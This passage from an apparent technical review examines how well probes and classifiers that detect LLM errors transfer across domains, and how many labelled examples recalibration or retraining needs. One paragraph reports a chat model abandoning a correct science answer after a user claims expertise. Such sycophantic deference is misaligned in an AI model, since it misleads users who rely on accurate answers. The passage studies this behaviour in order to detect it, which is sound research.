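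As in this example, most of the variation in hidden states lies along a few directions, so nearly perpendicular probes are weaker evidence of separate signals than they first appear. The new similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This isn't very surprising, because each domain's own probe was nearly perfect and any probe that agrees with it must also do well. An operator couldn't use the measure to predict transfer to a new domain, because computing it requires a probe trained on that domain.

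In one of the paper's hard cases, a chat model changes its answer to a science question after a user who claims expertise states a different one. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies. The probe trained on every domain did well on them, but its training data included such lies, so it is unclear whether it would work on a new domain. The paper recommends training on the most diverse data possible but warns that coverage is never guaranteed.

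*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found obstacles that exist even within a single subject. Its probes judged supplied statements about which country a city is in, and arithmetic equations. Three choices affected transfer in Llama-3.1-8B:

- In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain statements was nearly perfect on them and almost perfectly wrong on negated ones. By the middle layers, it was right on both.
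- A probe trained on counting the French cities in a list of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, where a probe trained on such lists scored 0.82. The model can handle a list of two by checking two facts, so this training probably taught the probe nothing about counting.
- Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement improved some transfers. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without the question and scored 0.96 with it.

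More varied training data may not help with harder arithmetic, because little signal may be available to a linear probe. With the added question, a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59 on other three-operation equations. A more flexible probe might still find a signal.

The most pessimistic findings concern "hallucination neurons", a tiny fraction of the units in a model's feed-forward layers whose activity predicts errors. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained sparse linear classifiers on these units in five models and six domains: trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code vulnerabilities. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on other domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each domain has its own mechanism and needs its own detector.

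Vaddi and Vaddi's results vary a lot between pairs of domains. Classifiers trained on science scored 0.722 on law, and the reverse transfer scored 0.698. They suggest this is because both subjects involve structured reasoning, but the datasets' shared multiple-choice format could also explain it. Some transfers fell far below chance, such as 0.210 from code to moral judgement with one model, though some test sets had as few as 26 examples. The code results add little evidence for separate mechanisms, because classifiers trained on code scored only 0.585 on code itself.

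A sparse classifier can select different neurons in different domains even when the signal is the same. It keeps a few neurons and drops others that carry almost the same information, and its choice among them can be arbitrary. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked this on Gemma 3 4B in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had not selected. The sets selected on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions shared one neuron, yet the TriviaQA classifier scored 0.721 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.628 for the classifier trained on Natural Questions. The TriviaQA classifier also scored 0.868 on the biomedical questions of BioASQ.

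The transfer scores themselves don't conflict, because Cavus and colleagues tested transfer between sets of factual questions, while Vaddi and Vaddi tested it between very different tasks. But Vaddi and Vaddi trained on only one domain at a time, so they didn't test whether a classifier trained on several domains together would do better.

### How far each account lets variety go

A small model shows what these accounts predict. Suppose that right and wrong answers in every dataset differ by $a$ standard deviations along a shared direction and by $b$ along a direction of that dataset's own, with all these directions perpendicular and equal noise everywhere. A probe that takes the difference of averages over $M$ equally large datasets keeps the shared part in full and only $1/M$ of each specific part. On a new dataset,

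$$AUROC = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2/M}}\right).$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, both invented:

| Training data | AUROC on a new dataset |
|---|---|
| 1 other dataset | 0.62 |
| 8 other datasets | 0.72 |
| 41 other datasets | 0.75 |
| Unlimited other datasets | 0.76 |
| The new dataset itself | 0.94 |

Training on more datasets reduces a probe's reliance on misleading directions, but it can't supply the direction specific to the new dataset. If general and specific directions coexist, as the spectrum hypothesis proposes, adding variety should help quickly at first, but the gains should level off before the probe matches one trained on the target. If each domain has only its own signal ($a = 0$), the pooled probe stays at 0.5 however many domains it is trained on. Variety closes the whole gap only if the domain-specific signal is negligible in the new domain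 or some training dataset shares it. If the problem is overfitting, as Jafar and colleagues' controls suggest for their probes, using fewer features or stronger penalties should recover some of the loss without new domains.

The hyperplane study is consistent with the middle position. Accuracy there was 54% after training on one dataset, about 70% after training on 41, and 79% when the test dataset and others from its task were added. ProbeDrift helps separate the effect of variety from that of volume, because every probe in its five conditions was trained on 1,800 labels. On Llama's short answers, the middle-layer probe did barely better after training on three summarisation datasets than after training on one. Most of the improvement came when the training mixture included data similar to the test set, and even then the probe stayed below MSP.

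## How many labelled examples are enough

Even with varied training data, a performance gap remains in a new domain. Labels from that domain might close it, but they are expensive when only a specialist can tell whether an answer is right. The number of labels an operator needs depends on the goal, which might be to beat a training-free score in a familiar domain, to transfer better by collecting more labels from the old domain, or to adapt an estimator with a few labels from the new one. Experiments have measured how performance changes with the number of labels in all three cases.

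In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained probes on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 25 to 500 graded answers to factual, logical and mathematical questions. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) worked on software that extracts values such as names and dates from scanned documents. A small vision-language model marks where each value appears on the page, and a neural network estimates whether the marked place is right. They trained this network on about 75,000 fields from business documents, then tested it on two unfamiliar kinds of form, FormNLU and VRDU.

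| Experiment | Source of the labels | Measure | Score by number of labels | Training-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | 16 benchmarks, not including the test set | AUROC and ECE | 200 to 20,000: beats the baselines from about 1,000, smaller gains after about 5,000 | True/False prompt and sampling |
| Nguyen, mean of three models | The test dataset | AUROC | 25: 0.62; 100: 0.66; 250: 0.63; 1,000: 0.64 | 0.68 |
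| Kale, probe before the answer | The test dataset | ECE | 25: 0.30; 500: 0.23 | None |
| Kale, probe after the answer | The test dataset | ECE | 25: 0.25; 500: 0.17 | None |
| Kale, probe before the answer | Other datasets in the same domain | ECE | 25: 0.41; 500: 0.31 | None |
| Stacey and colleagues | Nine other datasets | PRR | 1,800: 0.36; 3,600: 0.37; 7,200: 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Stacey and colleagues | A different task | PRR | 1,800: 0.30; 3,600: 0.17; 7,200: 0.32 | 0.42 |
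| Jafar and colleagues, medical | The test dataset, added to about 2,600 old labels | AUROC | 0: 0.619; 1 to 10: 0.604 to 0.615; 20: 0.627; 50: 0.641 | None |
| Harikrishnan and colleagues, FormNLU | The test dataset, after training on old labels | AUROC | 0: 0.641; about 120: 0.905 | 0.399 |
| Harikrishnan and colleagues, VRDU | The test dataset, after training on old labels | AUROC | 0: 0.675; about 120: 0.829 | 0.510 |

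Higher is better for AUROC and PRR, and lower is better for ECE. Rows with different measures can't be compared directly.

### Beating a training-free score

The most widely quoted figure, a thousand labels, comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who tested LoRA estimators on open-ended MMLU. MMLU was not among their 16 training benchmarks, so the figure applies to estimators trained on a broad mixture of similar questions. An estimator trained on MMLU's own questions might need fewer labels.

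The number of labels needed also depends on the baselines. In this experiment, a thousand labels were enough to beat two weak ones, the untrained True/False prompt and agreement among ten samples. The learning curve did not include the model's stated percentage, which ranked answers better than sampling did. Beating a stronger baseline might have taken more labels.

Kapoor and colleagues found that performance kept improving up to 20,000 labels, but the first thousand brought most of the benefit. This is encouraging, although good calibration may have required more than a thousand labels, since temperature scaling in the main results used a separate 2,000 graded answers.

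Nguyen found no such benefit for a classifier whose only input is an embedding of the question. According to the abstract, the classifier "never exceeds" the training-free log-probability, but the results section has the more careful "never consistently exceeds". The paper's table of AUROC on MMLU-Pro for each number of labels supports the second wording.

| Model | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | About 1,000 | Log-probability, no labels |
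|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.757 | 0.511 | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.620 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.624 | 0.470 | 0.692 | 0.681 | 0.623 | 0.646 | 0.650 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.484 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.566 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.678 |

The classifier beats log-probability in three of the eighteen runs, on Qwen with 25 labels and on Llama with 100 and 250. It also scores slightly higher on Llama in the paper's main comparison, 0.662 to 0.650.

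None of these wins is good evidence for training. Qwen's classifier fell from 0.757 to 0.511 when the labels doubled from 25 to 50, so the first score was almost certainly luck. Even with about 1,000 labels, it scored 0.620 here and 0.664 in the main comparison, a difference about as large as the gaps the table is supposed to measure.

Averaged over the three models, the classifier did no better with 1,000 labels than with 100, probably because its input, a question embedding, contains nothing about the answer. A probe on hidden states might still improve with more than 100 labels.

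Kale reports results with the fewest labelled examples. The method, called distillation, first trains a probe on correctness labels to score the hidden state after the model has answered. A second predictor then learns to reproduce the probe's confidence from the hidden state before the answer, so it can be used without generating anything. With 25 training examples, the second predictor had an average ECE of 0.265, compared with 0.303 for a probe trained directly on 25 correctness labels.

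But the first probe had already trained on the full training split, which is about a thousand graded answers under the paper's usual division of the data. The comparison is therefore between roughly a thousand labels and 25. The probes in the table of curves learn directly from correctness labels, so they show how many labels are actually needed. Distillation could still save labels in another way, because the second predictor could learn from any number of unlabelled questions.

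The ECE values also look worse when compared with the result of assigning every answer a confidence of 0.5. Kale built the test sets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set, which means this constant confidence would have an ECE of at most 0.15. That is lower than every average in the table, even with 500 labels, although a constant confidence cannot rank one answer above another.

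The high ECE probably reflects overconfidence, which is common when a classifier fits up to 128 features to a few hundred examples. If so, much of the improvement between 25 and 500 labels came from reduced overfitting. The improvement levelled off at around 300 to 400 labels. The learning curves don't include AUROC, so they don't show how many labels a probe needs to rank answers well. The paper also has no score based on token probabilities for comparison.

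### More labels from the old domain

An operator who already has a grading process for one domain can easily collect more labels there. Stacey and colleagues tested whether this helps by doubling and quadrupling ProbeDrift's usual 1,800 training answers, using Llama-3.1-8B and three of their test sets. The middle-layer probe's PRR rose from 0.59 to 0.62 in distribution and from 0.36 to 0.40 in the leave-one-out condition. When the probe was trained on a different task, its PRR fell and then recovered as the training set grew.

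These changes need to be compared with how much a probe's score varies between random seeds. Stacey and colleagues measured this variation by training the 1,800-answer probe five times.

| Middle-layer probe, 1,800 labels | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run in the learning curve | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Mean of five runs | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

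The standard deviation is 0.03, so two runs of the same leave-one-out probe would typically differ by about as much as the 0.04 gain from quadrupling the data. By that measure, the extra 5,400 labels produced no detectable improvement.

However, the 1,800-answer run used as the starting point happened to score well above its five-run mean in both shifted conditions. Compared with those means, quadrupling the labels raised the score by 0.09 in the leave-one-out condition and by 0.10 on a different task. The 0.09 gain is probably too large to be chance. More old-domain labels may therefore help more than the published curve suggests, and repeating the larger runs with several seeds would settle whether they do.

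Even if the gain is real, the probe trained on 7,200 labels from other datasets still scores 0.19 lower than the same probe trained on 1,800 labels from the test dataset. It also scores slightly lower than MSP, which averages 0.42 on these three test sets despite being useless on one of them. The choice of layer mattered more than the number of labels. In the leave-one-out condition, a last-layer probe with 7,200 labels reached only 0.22, which is lower than the middle-layer probe's score with a quarter of the labels.

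In Kale's results, a probe trained on 25 labelled answers from the test dataset was about as well calibrated on that dataset as one trained on 500 answers from other datasets in the same domain. Their average ECEs were 0.303 and 0.306. Both values are poor, so I would treat the twentyfold difference in labels as a sign that labels from the test dataset are more useful for calibration, not as a ratio to plan with. Kale found no stable benefit from more training data when the probe was moved between domains, for example from factual recall to mathematics.

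### A few labels from the new domain

If labels from the new domain help so much more, a few might be enough to correct an existing estimator. Jafar and colleagues tested this by adding between 1 and 50 labelled answers from the held-out dataset to the training data of each pooled medical pre-answer probe. They repeated each experiment with five random draws.

Adding up to ten new labelled answers made the probe slightly worse, and adding 50 raised its AUROC only from 0.619 to 0.641. The weighting probably explains the early losses. The new answers together counted as much as all of the roughly 2,600 old ones, so when there were ten, each had the weight of 260 old answers. A few unrepresentative answers could therefore change the probe substantially.

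Rare errors also limit what a probe can learn from 50 labels. At an error rate of 6.2%, which two of the nine medical datasets share, about half of all draws of ten labelled examples contain no wrong answers, and a draw of 50 contains about three. A probe can't learn what a wrong answer looks like from three examples, so in a domain like this, the number of wrong answers in a labelled set is a more useful measure than its total size.

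With fifty new labels, the pooled probe performed as well as one trained only on the target dataset. Using a random tenth of the features, with no new labels, had helped more, so a few labels apparently did little to correct the overfitting. Jafar and colleagues did not test the two together, though an operator would want to try that.

The results on reading datasets were a little better, with AUROCs of 0.772, 0.780 and 0.783 for 10, 20 and 50 labels, compared with 0.763 for the pooled probe with no labels. However, each of these figures comes from averaging the outputs of five probes trained on different draws, so the "ten-label" result may depend on nearly 50 labels.

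Harikrishnan and colleagues got a far larger improvement from a similar number of labels by continuing to train their network on about 120 labelled fields from the new kind of form. Its AUROC for detecting wrongly marked places rose by 0.264 on FormNLU and by 0.154 on VRDU, around 80% of the gain from using all the available labels. Training from scratch on the new labels did worse with every number of labels they tried, so the old training remained useful even though the old network transferred badly.

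They also looked at why it transferred badly. A linear model fitted to FormNLU's own labels detected wrongly marked places with an AUROC of 0.911, while one fitted to the original business documents scored 0.493. The network's inputs still contained the information, but in a different direction. Stacey and colleagues reached the same view about language-model probes.

This problem was easier than the medical one for several reasons. Errors were common, since the vision-language model marked the wrong place for about 41% of the fields in FormNLU and 30% in VRDU. The 120 labels therefore contained roughly 50 errors in FormNLU and 36 in VRDU. Forms are also repetitive. Every FormNLU document has the same twelve fields, so 120 labels include about ten examples of each. The network may have learned which of these fields the model tends to misplace, which would help only on this form. An operator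 who receives open-ended questions has no such fixed list of fields.

The gain is also smaller against the best method that needs no new labels. That method is a version of the network that ignores hidden states and instead checks whether text recognition finds the extracted value at the marked place. It scored 0.778 on FormNLU and 0.765 on VRDU. Scores with 120 labels were 0.127 higher on FormNLU and 0.064 higher on VRDU. The text recognition check, which provides independent evidence about an answer, recovered about half of the loss on FormNLU and more than half on VRDU.

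### Why a cut-off needs fewer labels than a ranking

An uncertainty score can fail in a new domain because its cut-off is wrong or because it ranks answers in the wrong order. Correcting the cut-off takes far fewer labelled examples than correcting the ranking.

To check a cut-off, an operator marks a sample of the answers that would pass it and counts the errors. If 5 out of 100 are wrong, the true error rate is between about 2% and 11%, with 95% confidence. If the first 29 are all correct, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 correct answers in a row. Comparing many possible cut-offs on the same sample also takes some extra labels. The number of features in the estimator doesn't affect how many labels are needed, because the operator is estimating a single proportion.

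To relearn a ranking, a probe has to find a direction among thousands. Suppose again that right and wrong answers form two round clouds whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, now in $k$ dimensions. A probe takes the difference between the average right answer and the average wrong one, using $n$ labels divided equally between them. Each average has an error variance of $2/n$ in every dimension, so their difference has $4/n$, which adds up to $4k/n$ over all the dimensions. The angle $\theta$ between the probe and the true direction is then roughly given by

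$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4k/n}.$$

Putting this into the earlier formula for AUROC gives the following values, if a perfectly aimed probe would score 0.90.

| Features | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 250 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 4,096 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A hundred labels are plenty for ten features but nearly useless for 4,096. Real probes need fewer labels than the bottom row implies, because most of the variation in hidden states lies along a few directions and a penalty on large weights suppresses much of the noise. The table also assumes, optimistically, that ten features would keep all of the difference between right and wrong answers. But it shows why cutting features helped Jafar and colleagues more than 50 labels did, and why starting from an old network helps. If the old direction is partly right, the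 new labels are only needed to correct it.

Recalibration is closer to resetting a cut-off than to relearning a ranking. If only the base rate of correct answers has changed, only the offset $b$ in Platt scaling needs to change. Temperature scaling has no offset. It divides a score's log-odds by a positive constant, so it cannot move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other.

This limitation matters in Kapoor and colleagues' programming test, where LLaMA-2 7B solved 3% of the problems but the fine-tuned estimator's typical confidence was close to 50%. Refitting the temperature on programs couldn't have closed that gap, but adding an offset could have, and fitting the offset would not take many labels. If someone graded 30 programs and only one worked, they could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 17%.

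The document experiment contains an example of each kind of failure. The estimates of whether the extracted values were right had an AUROC of 0.783 on VRDU but an ECE of 0.354. They ranked the values reasonably well, but the probabilities were badly off, so recalibration on a few dozen labels should have removed most of the calibration error. For the marked places, Harikrishnan and colleagues report what happens when an operator keeps a cut-off of 0.90.

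| | Original documents | FormNLU | VRDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked places that are right, all fields | 85% | 59% | 70% |
| Marked places that are right, fields above the cut-off | 96% | 67% | 75% |
| Share of fields above the cut-off | 67% | 54% | 23% |

On FormNLU, the network passed more than half of the fields as nearly certain and was wrong about a third of those. Its AUROC was 0.636, so a stricter cut-off would probably not have restored 96% accuracy for any useful share of the fields. This operator therefore needs the 120 labels to train a new ranking.

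A system can also have a low ECE and still fail in a way that recalibration would not fix. Before fine-tuning, the vision-language model marked the right place for only 1.9% of FormNLU's fields. The network gave nearly everything a low probability and so had an apparently excellent ECE of 0.006, but it accepted only 1% of the fields at a cut-off of 0.50. When base rates are this extreme, Harikrishnan and colleagues recommend always reporting both how many answers a system accepts and how many of those are right.

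### Spending the same labels on a training-free score

An operator with a hundred new labels could use them to train a probe, set a cut-off for MSP, or help choose between MSP and perplexity, which differed greatly on some datasets. Smaller differences between scores take more labels to detect. With 931 test answers, Nguyen estimated log-probability's lead over a trained classifier on Qwen at 0.049, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.087. With 120 answers, that interval would be nearly three times as wide, and a lead of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from zero. Differences as large as those on the document forms would still be detectable.

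Supporters of supervised estimation can claim that about a hundred labels from the new domain are sometimes enough to restore a ranking, as long as errors are common and the domain is narrow. On those forms, the training-free alternative was the vision-language model's own probability for the place it marked. It ranked fields at or below chance, so no cut-off or recalibration would have made it useful. Sceptics can answer that a probe did no better than MSP even with four times as many labels from the old domain, and that 50 labels from the new domain barely helped on medical questions.

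Neither side has run the experiment that matters most for short factual answers, where MSP already ranks answers well. It would use the same hundred labelled examples from a new domain to retrain a probe and to set the cut-off for a training-free score, then compare how many correct answers each method accepts at the same error rate.
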